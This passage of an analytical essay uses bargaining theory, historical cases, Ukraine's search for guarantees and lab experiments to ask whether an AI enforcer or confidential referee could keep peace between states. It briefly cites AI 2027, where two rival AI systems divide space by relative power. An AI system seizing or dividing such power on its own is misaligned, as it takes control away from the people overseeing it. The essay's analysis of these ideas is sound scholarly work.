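Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that had served the government, seized power together in 2021. They went to war for control of the state in 2023 after a dispute over merging the RSF into the army, and no authority above them could guarantee the terms of a merger. Bartlett reports that the RSF killed tens of thousands of civilians in massacres after it took the city of El Fasher in 2025. She also mentions the Tanzanian government's crackdown on protests that year, which the Uppsala researchers class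 as violence against civilians, and a stronger government would not have made those protesters safer.

### Ukraine's search for a guarantor

The talks on ending the war in Ukraine show how difficult it is to find a guarantor during a war. Ukraine has relied on promises before. RFE/RL's *Zelenskyy* recalls that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet-era nuclear arsenals in the 1990s. In return, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to threaten or use force against them. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion in 2022.

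Ukrainian officials argue that a peace deal without guarantees would only prepare the way for another invasion. In December 2025, American envoys in Berlin offered what officials called an "Article 5-like" agreement, after the NATO treaty clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Global News' *Ukraine peace talks see agreements on security guarantees, EU membership* (2025) reports that European leaders also proposed a multinational force led by Europe and supported by the US, and a peacetime Ukrainian army of 800,000. President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted the guarantees to be legally binding and approved by the US Congress.

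Almost a year later, the parties had still not settled what the guarantee would involve. According to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026), American negotiators had privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases. Zelensky told allies that he did not understand what the American commitments would mean without them. An "Article 5-like" promise does not specify who would respond to an attack or whether they would have to use force. Even NATO's Article 5 lets each ally decide what action is necessary.

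He also wanted the guarantee to outlast Donald Trump's presidency: "Preferably forever, or at least for decades." The province example gives one reason to want a long guarantee. If A is about to grow much stronger, B prefers an even split to fighting now only if enforcement will last at least 24 years. With only two years of enforcement, the agreement would be worth about 3.9 to B in the worst case, less than half of what B could expect from fighting.

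A reliable guarantee can also be worth a concession. American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas, the eastern region that Russia claims, in exchange for NATO membership. B would face a similar choice. It would accept any share above 0.4 a year with a permanent guarantee, but without one it might prefer war to a promise of half the province.

Russia has repeatedly rejected NATO-like guarantees and foreign troops in Ukraine, and Russian officials have said that such troops would be a "legitimate target". One American official told the Kyiv Independent that Vladimir Putin seemed more willing in private to consider an Article 5-like arrangement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November 2026 that any guarantee would have to be acceptable to Russia. According to the newspaper, the guarantees strong enough to convince Ukraine may be the ones Russia refuses.

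The American general who commands NATO's forces in Europe and representatives of the European Union joined talks in Kyiv on 30 November 2026. UA.News' *Zelenskyy Summarized the Results of Talks with the U.S. and the EU* (2026) reports that the participants discussed specific options for the guarantees and that negotiators would prepare a summit between Ukraine and the United States over the following weeks. The fighting continued, and Ukraine expected new Russian attacks that winter.

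Russia may object to NATO troops because it sees them as a rival's army, and therefore as a partisan enforcer. A machine that neither side could redirect would meet that objection. But Russia may instead want to remain free to attack or make further demands, in which case it would object to any guarantor that worked, including a machine. Likewise, A in the province example would accept equal shares this year but refuse them once it had grown stronger.

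The war is also a dispute over territory. Russia insists on owning the regions it claims, and Ukraine will not recognise the occupied part of the Donbas as Russian. A perfect guarantee would help hold a border in place, but the two governments would still have to agree where it runs.

### What carries over to a machine

A machine could avoid the failures that came from a guarantor's reluctance to fight. When a breach occurs, a human guarantor has to decide whether the settlement is worth its soldiers' lives. Suppose an outside power values peace in the province at 1 and expects losses of 2 from intervening. It will stay at home, A knows this, and the guarantee deters nobody. A machine built to punish breaches would not weigh casualties, face an election or lose interest in a distant country. That reliability would have mattered in Somalia and Rwanda, and Zelensky is asking for it when he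 says that the guarantee must outlast one president.

The costs would be different, but somebody would still have to pay for the machine's weapons, repairs and electricity. If it depended on yearly contributions, a rising A could weaken it by paying late, perhaps leaving it as short of resources as the missions Fortna describes. The parties could avoid this by giving it its own income and factories, but then it would be more dangerous if someone captured it.

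Bias is harder to judge. Unlike an outside power, which usually has allies and interests of its own, a machine that the rivals build together need not have any. But governments have turned their forces on their own people, which shows that an enforcer's conduct depends heavily on who can give it orders, and we know of no enforcer that nobody could capture.

Other failures had nothing to do with the guarantor's character. An ambiguous mandate leaves it unclear when a UN force should act, and ambiguous rules would create the same problem for a machine. The terms that Werner and Yuen call unnatural would still give one side a reason to attack, although a strong enough machine could deter that side. A guarantor also cannot enforce an agreement that the parties refuse to sign.

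The evidence for peacekeeping also comes mostly from countries much weaker than the powers that sent the troops. A few thousand soldiers may tip the balance between a poor government and a rebel army, especially if larger forces could follow them. No outside power today is much stronger than the United States, China or Russia. In the province example, the armed enforcer needed forces more than half the size of both rivals' combined to hold a state with a decisive lead in AI to an even split, and no peacekeeping mission has come close to that.

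## Whether a machine can settle disputes about hidden strength

An enforcer can uphold an agreement only after the parties reach one, and hidden strength may prevent them from doing so. Suppose A has either a 70% or a 30% chance of beating B. Both cases are equally likely, and only A knows which is true. War destroys a fifth of the province as before, so fighting is worth 0.56 a year to a strong A and 0.24 to a weak one. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

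If B offers 0.56, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 0.44. If B offers 0.24, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.76, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The low offer is worth 0.50 to B on average, so B makes it, and war follows half the time. The two states together lose an average of 0.10 a year, or 2 in all. B would offer 0.56 only if it thought the chance that A was strong was above about 62%.

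Perfect enforcement of agreements does not change this calculation. A strong A turns down 0.24 because the offer is too low, even if B is certain to honor it, so the war starts without anyone having broken a promise.

The enforcer could also punish A for attacking even without an agreement between the two. A would then accept less, and once the expected penalty exceeded 2.4, B would prefer an offer that both a strong and a weak A would take. But a strong A would then get less than 0.44 a year, when it could have had 0.56 by fighting, so an A that already knew it was strong would not submit to such an enforcer.

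The machine might prevent such a dispute if the states make a deal before A learns its own strength. At that point A and B each expect 0.4 a year from war, and both prefer an even split. If A then turns out to be strong, it could gain 1.2 by attacking, but an expected penalty above 1.2 would hold it to the deal. Enforcement can therefore work when the deal is made before there is any hidden strength, but states already in a dispute usually know things about their own strength that the other side doesn't.

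### Peace without inspection

Some settlements would work even if nobody found out how strong A is. If war were certain, it would be worth 0.40 a year to B on average, so B would rather concede up to 0.60 than fight. A fixed share for A between 0.56 and 0.60 is therefore better than certain war for both sides, however strong A is. If the split is binding, it also holds after B learns A's strength. With A's share at 0.58, B could gain 2.8 by attacking if it later learned that A was weak, so an enforcer would have to threaten a penalty larger than that.

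B prefers its gamble to any of these fixed splits, because the gamble is worth 0.50 and even the best split leaves it only 0.44. B will agree to a fixed split only if it cannot make its low offer, for instance because an arbitrator makes the only proposal.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any negotiating procedure could guarantee peace. They could not examine every procedure, so they used the revelation principle from economics. Under this principle, the outcome of any complicated negotiation can be reproduced by a simple one in which each side reports its secret, a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome, and neither side gains by lying. So if no simple procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

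In the province example, if there is never a war, a weak A risks nothing by claiming to be strong, so the rule must give A the same average share whether it is strong or weak. That share has to be at least 0.56, or a strong A would fight, and B needs at least 0.40. Together they need 0.96 of the province, which is possible. But if war destroyed only a tenth of the province, a strong A would need 0.63 and B would need 0.45. That adds up to 1.08, which is more than the whole province, so no procedure could guarantee peace. A procedure can guarantee peace only if war would destroy at least a sixth of the province.

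Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for two states that both hide their strength. If war would do little enough damage and each side can still refuse the terms and fight, every procedure leaves some chance of war. They also find that a third country or an international organisation could remove that chance with a subsidy. In the example with 10% destruction, a subsidy of 0.08 a year, or 1.6 in all, would be enough, and an enforcer with its own income could pay it.

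Their example of hidden strength is the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. After the 1967 war, few people doubted that Israel would fight if attacked, but Egypt and Syria were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

A good mediator can make war much less likely even when nobody can guarantee peace. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) studied two rivals that may each be strong or weak. To apply their model to the province, suppose each state has a 25% chance of being strong. A strong state beats a weak one 70% of the time, and states of equal strength have even odds. A strong state then expects 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.52 a year from war, so it rejects an even split. If an even split is the only proposal, there is war whenever at least one side is strong, which is 44% of the time.

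If each side privately reports its strength to an arbitrator who can impose terms, the best such arbitrator splits the province equally between two weak states and gives a strong state about 55.5% of it against a weak one. When both claim to be strong, it lets them fight in 16 cases out of 19. Weak states report honestly because claiming to be strong would risk that war. Overall, war happens one time in 19, or about 5%.

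Even a mediator with no power to impose a settlement can do just as well. A strong state would reject 0.555 if it knew its rival was weak, since it could get 0.56 by fighting. The mediator avoids this problem by leaving the strong state unsure of its rival's strength. When the two sides differ in strength, it proposes 0.56 for the stronger about 91% of the time and an even split otherwise. A strong state offered an even split cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. It puts the chance that the rival is weak at 62.5%, so fighting is worth 0.625 × 0.56 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.50. That is the same as the even split, so it has no reason to refuse.

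Hörner and colleagues conclude that good management of information can make enforcement power unnecessary. Their conclusion applies to disputes in which strength is hidden but does not change, so nobody has a later chance to break the deal. In such disputes, a machine would be useful because it keeps secrets and follows its rule.

The rule is hard to follow because the mediator has to be willing to quit. A human mediator who wants peace will be tempted to keep trying when both sides claim to be strong. If the parties expect this, weak states have less reason to admit they are weak. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may achieve no more than direct talks. A machine could be more reliable at quitting, but its builders would have to accept that it will deliberately let some wars happen.

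Mediation is common enough for such improvements to matter. Hörner and colleagues cite a count in which 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001 had a mediator, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards.

### A confidential referee

If a machine could check A's strength, the threat of war would not be needed to keep anyone honest. An AI system could act as a confidential referee, examining A's forces and plans and announcing only a split. It might give a strong A 0.61 a year and a weak A 0.29. Either amount is 0.05 more than A would get if B made its low offer, which a weak A would accept and a strong A would answer by fighting. B gets 0.39 or 0.71, which averages 0.55 instead of 0.50. The two states avoid war and divide the 0.10 a year that this saves on average.

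The referee relies on what it can verify, so this does not contradict Fey and Ramsay's result, which applies to procedures that rely on what the parties choose to claim.

Its inspection would also be easier than an arms control inspection in one important way. An arms inspector has to find what a state is hiding. In a negotiation, A wants to look strong, so it has every reason to show the referee its best forces, and the referee only has to check that they are real. States do fake strength. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over a parade several times to make its air force look larger. A referee that could inspect the hangars would easily detect this.

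Estimating the odds of victory from an inventory is harder. Fearon notes that war is so complex that analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions. The surplus from avoiding war leaves some room for error. If the referee estimates A's chance of winning at 70% and picks the middle of the bargaining range, A gets 0.66. Both sides still prefer this to war if A's true chance is anywhere between 57.5% and 82.5%. But both sides have to believe the referee, and an overconfident leader may not.

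A may not need a referee if it can show its strength without reducing it. A strong A could invite B's generals to see its army. Economists who study disclosure have found that, under a wide range of conditions, the option to disclose leads everyone to reveal what they know, because the strong show their strength and anyone who refuses looks weak. B would offer 0.56 to an A that opened its bases and 0.24 to one that kept them closed, and both offers would be accurate.

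### What Japan could not show Russia

Fearon's main example of this difficulty is the Russo-Japanese War, in which Japan could not safely reveal its plan. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would have drawn resources away from Europe, but they expected Japan to settle for less rather than attack. Most European observers shared their confidence, but the British, recently allied with Japan, knew the Japanese forces better.

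When Japan's leaders decided on war at an imperial council on 4 February 1904, the navy asked for two more weeks to improve its chances at sea. Four days later, Japanese ships made a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that Russia thought it had a 90% chance of winning and so demanded 0.72 of the stake, while Japan, with an even chance, needed 0.40. If Japan had proved its odds were even by explaining its plan, Russia could have prepared, and Japan's chance might have dropped to 35%. Japan would then have had to accept as little as 0.28.

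A confidential referee could have examined Japan's plan and announced an even split without saying why. Russia would have learned that Japan was stronger than it looked, but not where Japan would attack. It would still have had to decide whether to believe a machine over its own generals.

### What the split gives away

The announcement still contains information. In the province example, B can work out from the number 0.61 that A is strong. If A looked weak from outside, B can also conclude that A has some hidden advantage and start looking for it.

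How much this matters depends on where A's strength comes from. If A has more tanks than B thought, it still has them after B finds out. But if A has found a flaw in B's air defences, B may be able to remove A's advantage by discovering the flaw and repairing it. Suppose B does so within a year, reducing A's chance of winning from 70% to 30%. Without an enforcer, B can then demand new terms that leave A only 0.24 a year. The settlement would be worth 0.61 + 19 × 0.24 = 5.17 to A, compared with 11.2 from fighting at once. If A thinks B has more than about a 14% chance of finding the flaw, it prefers war to using the referee.

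An enforcer solves this part of the problem. If it upholds the 0.61 whatever happens to A's advantage, A loses nothing when B repairs its defences. B could gain 3.4 by attacking a weakened A, so the expected penalty has to exceed that. The referee's inspection lets the parties find a bargain, and the enforcer makes it safe for A to be inspected.

Another way to protect the secret is to make the terms depend less on it. A fixed share of 0.58 reveals nothing about A, because it would be the same if A were weak. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model does this to a lesser degree when it sometimes proposes an even split to unequal rivals. This approach has limits, however, because a strong A must still get about as much as it could win by fighting.

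### Disclosure with conditions

A and B might also protect their secrets by agreeing in advance how they will use what they learn. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also see its weak point.

In the province, suppose A's weak point is in one of two places. If B raids the right place, B gains 1 and A loses 3. If B raids the wrong place, B loses 2. B will not raid blindly, because it would lose 0.5 on average. After an inspection, B would know where to strike. A strong A that accepted inspection would gain 1 from the referee's settlement but lose 3 in the raid, so it would refuse inspection and fight. B can therefore no longer infer from a refusal that A is weak.

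DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side chooses a device, a binding rule that determines what that side reveals and does, depending on the other side's device. A's device might reveal A's strength only if B's device binds B to accept the agreed split and not to exploit the weak point. Otherwise, A reveals nothing and resorts to a punishment.

They prove that with such devices, A and B can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure if the other kept its secrets and did it as much harm as possible. This includes every efficient outcome, and hence peace. A and B do not need a mediator, but they still have to agree on which outcome to aim for.

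Each side will disclose its strength only if the other will, so their reasoning could become circular. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that avoids this. It runs the other side's program to see whether that program would disclose and cooperate, then responds the same way. On a small random fraction of occasions, a shared random signal makes both programs cooperate without checking, which stops them from simulating each other forever. This makes them slightly exploitable. If the fraction is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff, or 0.4 if that payoff is the whole province.

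Sharing the programs could give secrets away, since a rival might read them in the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other completely but act only inside the box, and they would report to the original agents only what each side's device allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Human inspectors can't offer this protection because they can't be made to forget a war plan they have seen.

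DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present human institution or AI system is transparent enough, or good enough at making conditional commitments, to do all this. A state would also have to show that the code it shared actually governed its behaviour. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on training AI agents to make commitments to each other, argues that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

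Using the box for disputes between states raises a further problem, because an army's strength lies in its soldiers, stores and plans, while an AI agent's abilities may be largely visible in its own code. The proof assumes that whatever a side discloses is true. If A forged a report on its missiles, a copy inside the box could reason perfectly about the report and still be wrong, so a person or machine would have to inspect the missiles.

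### Resolve

A machine can count missiles, but a government's resolve is harder to assess because it concerns what the government would do in a situation that has not happened yet. The government itself may not know. Cabinet papers could give the machine some evidence, at least until ministers began writing them to influence its assessment.

If a state let an AI system decide whether to fight, a referee might be able to measure the state's resolve by inspecting that system. But the state could build in as much resolve as it liked. A government that cared little about a disputed province could train a system to fight to the end for it, and the referee would accurately report the system's resolve. Making resolve measurable would thus encourage states to race to commit themselves first.

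Peace may be possible even if no one can tell how determined each state is. Fey and Ramsay show that if both sides know the odds and only the costs of war are hidden, some procedure can always keep the peace. The procedure can simply give each side a share equal to its chance of winning. At even odds, war is worth at most 0.5 a year to either state, however little the damage matters to it, so neither has a reason to refuse an even split. In the earlier example, where A did not know whether B was determined, A accepted a 30% risk of war to get more than half. An arbitrator that allowed only the even split would have removed that risk.

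By the same logic, a procedure that never leads to war cannot give determined states a larger share on average, since every state would then act determined. Fey and Ramsay found that determined states do better than others only under procedures that sometimes end in war. Determined states may therefore prefer to bargain without an arbitrator, as A does in that example, hoping to exploit a less determined rival.

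So inspection is most useful for strength, which a machine can at least partly verify. A machine mostly cannot verify resolve, but inspection is least necessary there. Strength and resolve overlap, however. Fearon lists a population's willingness to endure a long war and the intentions of other countries among the secrets that affect a state's chance of winning. If B's people would fight on for ten years, A's odds may be much worse than a comparison of the two armies suggests, and B could reject a split based on that comparison. The referee could also inspect every base in B and still be unable to determine whether B's ally would join in.

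Governments also hide their resolve for reasons that have little to do with the other side's offer. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria because he feared that Germany would look like the aggressor and lose support at home and in Britain. For the same reason, he avoided asking directly what Britain would do. According to Fearon, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down. A confidential intermediary might have let each side ask about the other's intentions earlier, but it could not have ensured honest answers.

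Some states fight to influence an audience beyond their immediate enemy. Fearon mentions that writers sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. A rising state may also start a war to prove that it is stronger than others realise. A referee could prove this without a war by publishing an assessment of the state's forces, if the state was willing to give up some secrecy. But it could not prove in a comparable way to a small nation's neighbours that the nation would fight.

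## Whether stakes that cannot be divided still lead to war

In the settlements discussed so far, A and B have nearly always shared the province's yield. If the whole province must go to one of them, the other would rather fight. Fearon thought states could usually avoid this by trading or paying, while Powell saw indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. If Powell is right, an enforcer could help here too, but only if it were strong.

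### Payments and turns

The side that loses the main prize can get something else in return. Suppose the province consists of a holy city worth 12, which neither side will split, and farmland worth 8. If A takes the city and B the farmland, B gets as much as it could expect from a war. If the city were worth less than 12 of the total 20, both would do better than by fighting. If it were worth 16, B would get only 4 and would want at least 4 more, in money or in a concession on some other dispute. A could give up to 8 and still do no worse than by fighting.

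Fearon also mentions that states could alternate between outcomes. Suppose A and B take turns holding the whole province. If each turn lasts seven years or less, even the side waiting for its turn does better than by fighting. With eight-year turns, waiting is worth slightly less than 8, the value of fighting, so the side without the province attacks.

Taking turns is less reliable if holding the province makes the holder stronger. If the holder had a 65% chance of winning a war, it would refuse to leave after even a single year, because fighting would be worth 10.4 and handing over the province only about 9.7. An expected penalty of 0.7 would make it leave, so even a weak enforcer could make this arrangement work.

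### Powell's lottery

In some disputes, the two sides can neither compensate each other with payments nor take turns holding the stake. Powell begins by observing that a war over an indivisible stake is already a lottery. Each side might get everything or nothing, and the fighting destroys part of the prize. A and B could instead draw lots with the same odds. Each would then have an even chance of a province worth 20, or 10 on average, compared with 8 from war. Even a government that hates gambling should prefer the draw, since war offers the same odds of winning a smaller prize.

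The method also works for unequal rivals. In Powell's example, side A expects to win a war against side B five times in six, so the two can roll a die and give A the stake on five of the six faces. The roll is worth 16.7 to A and 3.3 to B, while war is worth 13.3 and 2.7. Both sides prefer the roll to fighting, so indivisibility alone cannot explain why they fight.

If the die lands on the sixth face, A loses the province but keeps its army, and it can still expect 13.3 from a war. Nothing stops A from attacking, and B knows this before the roll. Both sides want the lottery, but it fails because the loser would gain by ignoring the result. This is a commitment problem, which is why Powell denied that indivisible stakes are a separate cause of war.

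An enforcer can solve this problem only if it can punish a state that has nothing left to lose in the province. At even odds, a state that holds half the province has no reason to attack, but a state that has just lost a draw can gain 8 by attacking. The table compares these two states in the situations from earlier sections.

| Attacker's situation | Chance of winning a war | Expected penalty needed to uphold an even split | Expected penalty needed to uphold an even draw that the attacker lost |
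|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% | None | 8 |
| Advantage of striking first | 65% | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| Rising rival | 80% | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| Decisive lead in AI | 95% | 5.2 | 15.2 |

Enforcing a random draw between equally strong states requires a larger penalty than holding a state with a decisive lead in AI to an even split. Weighting the draw in favour of the stronger side makes that side lose less often, but does not reduce the penalty needed when it does lose.

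The kind of punishment also matters. Defending the victim works well when the attacker already has something worth keeping. A state that loses the draw for a province has nothing there to lose, so any chance of winning it by force is better than accepting the result, unless war would also take lives, money or land elsewhere. Real wars do take these things, but an enforcer that relied only on defence would still have to make victory very unlikely. Otherwise it must be able to threaten something else the loser values, such as its trade.

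Repeating the draw at regular intervals would make this much easier. If A and B draw again every four years, the loser has an even chance of winning the next draw. That prospect is worth about 8.1 today, so the loser has no reason to fight as long as the odds stay even. If they draw again only every five years, the prospect is worth about 7.7 and the loser attacks. The parties can't repeat the draw if the stake can be awarded only once and permanently.

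### Coin flips in the laboratory

People settle some disputes over valuable things by chance. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art. The loser could not take the contract by force, so the game resembles Powell's lottery with an enforcer in place.

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, tested a binding coin flip on students. Pairs competed for a prize of 100 tokens that only one of them could win. Each player made a bid, and a higher bid gave a better chance of winning. Both lost their bids whoever won. One player was stronger, and each token they bid counted for 1.5 or 4 times as much as their rival's. Of the 180 participants, 88 could avoid the contest if both players in a pair agreed to flip a fair coin, and the loser then had to accept the result.

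If both players bid optimally, a player who is only slightly stronger expects 36 tokens from a contest and should prefer a coin flip, which is worth 50. A much stronger player expects 64 and should refuse the flip. Near-equal pairs should therefore never fight, and unequal pairs always should. In the experiment, near-equal pairs fought in 40% of rounds and unequal pairs in 63%. Both still kept more of the 100 tokens when the coin flip was available. Near-equal pairs kept 76 on average, compared with 45 without it, and unequal pairs kept 76, compared with 55.

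The unequal pairs could use only a fair coin. A coin that favoured the much stronger player between 64% and 96% of the time would have been better for both players than a contest, since the weaker player expected only 4 from fighting. Powell's die is likewise better than fighting for both sides when states are unequal.

A second experiment removed the enforcement. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, paired 198 students with equally strong partners for 30 rounds and let the loser of each coin flip reject the result and fight. Standard theory predicts that losers will always fight, because they could expect 25 tokens from fighting and nothing from accepting, but they accepted the result more than half the time.

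| | Rounds in which both agreed to flip | Losers who accepted the result | Rounds without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had to see the flip | All | 58% | 54% |
| Flipping was voluntary and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Flipping was voluntary and cost each player 5 tokens | 26% | 78% | 20% |

The fee discouraged most pairs from flipping, but those who paid it were more likely to keep their word. Kimbrough and colleagues think the best explanation is that paying shows a willingness to cooperate, and that people who intend to reject a bad result are less likely to pay. Players lost the fee whether or not they accepted the result, so it did not penalize rejection. A machine enforcer could instead ask for a deposit and return it to whoever accepted the result. This might also screen out insincere parties, and at even odds a deposit worth more than 8 would deter the loser from fighting.

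When a coin flip was free and voluntary but its result was not binding, pairs avoided conflict 41% of the time. In a separate experiment with binding results, near-equal pairs avoided conflict 60% of the time. This suggests that enforcement helps, though the experiments differed in other ways, including how evenly matched the players were.

These results apply more to repeated draws than to a single one. The players met the same partner in every round, so they could hope to win the next flip or might fear revenge for rejecting the current one. They were also playing for only about a dollar a round. A government that had just lost a province permanently would have a much stronger reason to fight, and it would have no later draw to hope for.

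### Holy places and sacred values

A lottery also requires both sides to put the stake at risk, and some people refuse. The political scientist Ron Hassner argues that believers see a holy place as a single whole with fixed boundaries. To them, splitting it would destroy its holiness, and nothing could replace it, including money. Stacie Goddard, who has studied Jerusalem and Northern Ireland, puts more weight on how leaders bargain. To win support at home, leaders justify their claims in ways that leave no room for the rival's, and then they cannot accept a division without abandoning their own case.

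Goddard's account fits Fearon's suspicion that indivisibility usually comes from domestic politics. At the Camp David talks, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat reportedly said that a billion Muslims would never forgive him if he did not get full sovereignty in East Jerusalem. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had no mandate to compromise. An enforcer could have protected the Palestinians from Israeli breaches of an agreement, but it could not have protected Arafat from a backlash among his own public.

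In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether payments make such compromises easier. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises on offer, but some rejected any trade, however much their people would gain. About 46% of settlers rejected any trade that gave up land, and 54% of students rejected any trade over Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. Around 80% of refugees rejected any trade over the right of return.

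Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first was a compromise, such as an Israeli withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. The second added a material benefit, and settlers, for instance, read that the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years. In the third, the other side gave up something it held sacred, such as the Palestinian claim to a right of return.

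The benefit made the deal more acceptable to people who merely disliked the compromise, but it made those who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on them. The odds of strong support for a violent response fell by three quarters among these settlers, and the odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack fell by about half among the refugees.

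In some versions of this study, the added benefit was a life free from the threat of war or terrorism, which is roughly what a machine enforcer would offer. Settlers who held the issue sacred reacted badly to that too. The symbolic concessions worked even though they did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would be carried out, so doubt about the other side's promises does not explain why these participants refused.

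Ginges and colleagues conclude that making fighting more harmful to those who do it can backfire in the same way as increasing the benefits of peace, but they tested only benefits. *What Sustains Wars*, a later account of research on people who fight for sacred causes, similarly warns that material incentives and punishments could backfire when used against devoted adversaries. A penalty might still deter a government whose supporters are this devoted, since governments also have armies and budgets to protect. It would be less likely to deter a small group of believers, and an enforcer might have to stop them physically.

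These deals were also hypothetical, and the samples came from groups with especially strong views. In spring 2022, Cavatorta and colleagues surveyed representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis. They defined one possible change for each of eight disputed issues, including settlements, holy sites and the location of the two capitals. Each issue could change or stay as it was, which gave 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. Participants ranked eight of these deals together with the existing situation.

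They estimated from the rankings that both publics would, on average, prefer 55 of the 256 deals to the existing situation. This supports Fearon's view that combining many issues can make a dispute divisible. But the method assumes that people will trade one issue for another, which the absolutists in the earlier study refused to do. An average can also hide a minority who would fight any deal. The survey predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and exposure to violence had already made Israelis less willing to compromise.

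A symbolic exchange may help start a negotiation that money cannot. In 2006, a Hamas spokesman said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. A retired Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on surveys and interviews with leaders to argue that changing how the parties describe such issues can help them get past the issues. A machine could help look for acceptable wording, but an apology it extracted under threat would probably mean little to the people who wanted it.

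### First place

Only one state can be the richest, so top rank cannot be divided. War may not damage rank, though, as it does the province. If A and B care only about being the leading power, neither gains by settling with a coin flip, because one of them will lead after a war too and each has the same even chance.

Few governments care about rank alone. Suppose first place is worth 20 to each state and each counts the deaths and damage of a war as a loss of 2. An evenly matched war is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to each, as in the province example, so an even draw, worth 10, is better for both. The loser of the draw again gains 8 by fighting, so the enforcer needs the same strength as before.

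A tie is easier to uphold if the rivals can accept one. Both prefer a tie to war if each values it at more than 40% of sole first place. An enforcer could keep them level by limiting both, and neither would want to fight as long as the odds stayed even. If a tie is worth less than that to them, they are back to drawing lots. Each could also lead in a different field, but this helps only if they differ in which field they care about more.

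Whether states could share first place in advanced AI depends on why they want it. A state that fears what its rival would do with a decisive lead needs safety, which an enforcer can provide to both sides at once. A state that wants the income can accept a share of it. In both cases, the prize looks indivisible because nobody trusts the winner to share it. An enforcer strong enough to restrain the winner would solve that problem, but it would not satisfy a government that values being ahead in itself.

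### The long-term future

Much of the control over the long-term future is easy to divide, because space contains an enormous number of stars. In *AI 2027*, two rival AI systems split the resources of space according to their relative power. Two states that want room to live by their own values could do the same. Neither would need to rule the other's share, as long as something stopped each from attacking the other later.

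Rules meant to apply everywhere are harder to divide. Fearon gave abortion as a possible indivisible issue in domestic politics, though he did not find the example wholly convincing. People who think a practice is wrong usually think it is wrong on the other side of a border too. If A objects to something B wants to do, giving each of them half the stars doesn't settle the dispute, because B could still do it in its half.

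Even so, A may think that half as much of the practice is half as bad. The two can then bargain over the amount, and A might give B more stars in return for tighter limits. The issue becomes all or nothing only if A thinks that a single instance anywhere is as bad as having the practice everywhere. If B insists on the practice just as firmly, no amount of territory will settle the dispute.

They could still draw lots over the rule, but this is difficult if the enforcer will uphold the result forever, because the loser cannot hope for another draw. Taking turns would not help, since A objects to even one instance. The necessary penalty also grows with the value of the stake. At even odds it is 40% of the rule's value to the loser, and a state that considers the future ruined may have little left that it would mind losing. Leaving the loser a large share of everything else would give it something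 to protect. Without that, the enforcer would have to be able to defeat any attack.

An enforcer can therefore make a deal possible when both sides would agree to draw lots for the stake and the only obstacle is that the loser might be tempted to break the agreement. It can also do so when a state would settle for a share if it could count on keeping it. If a government will not risk the stake in a draw at any odds, and will not take anything in exchange for it, the enforcer has no agreement to uphold. It could still prevent a war by making an attack hopeless, but one side would then live under terms it had never accepted.

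## Whether arms races would end or move to the time before signing

Rivals who never fight still pay for armies, which deter attack and win them better terms. In the province example, raising A's chance of winning by ten percentage points makes war worth 0.08 more a year to A, so B has to offer that much more. If B arms just as fast, the odds stay even and both have spent the money for nothing. Most bargaining models, like the calculations so far, leave out this expense. They take each side's strength as given and compare war with a peace in which armies cost nothing to maintain.

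### When peace costs more than war

Powell showed in 1993 that both sides can prefer war to peace once the upkeep of their armies is counted. Suppose A and B equally share a yield of 1 a year, and each must spend 0.12 a year to deter the other. Peace then leaves each with 0.38. War would destroy 0.20 of the yearly yield, so at even odds it is worth 0.40 a year to each side if the winner can then disband its army. No other split of the yield would make both prefer peace, because the two armies together use up 0.24 a year, more than war destroys. If each needs to spend only 0.03 on deterrence, peace leaves each with 0.47 and neither attacks.

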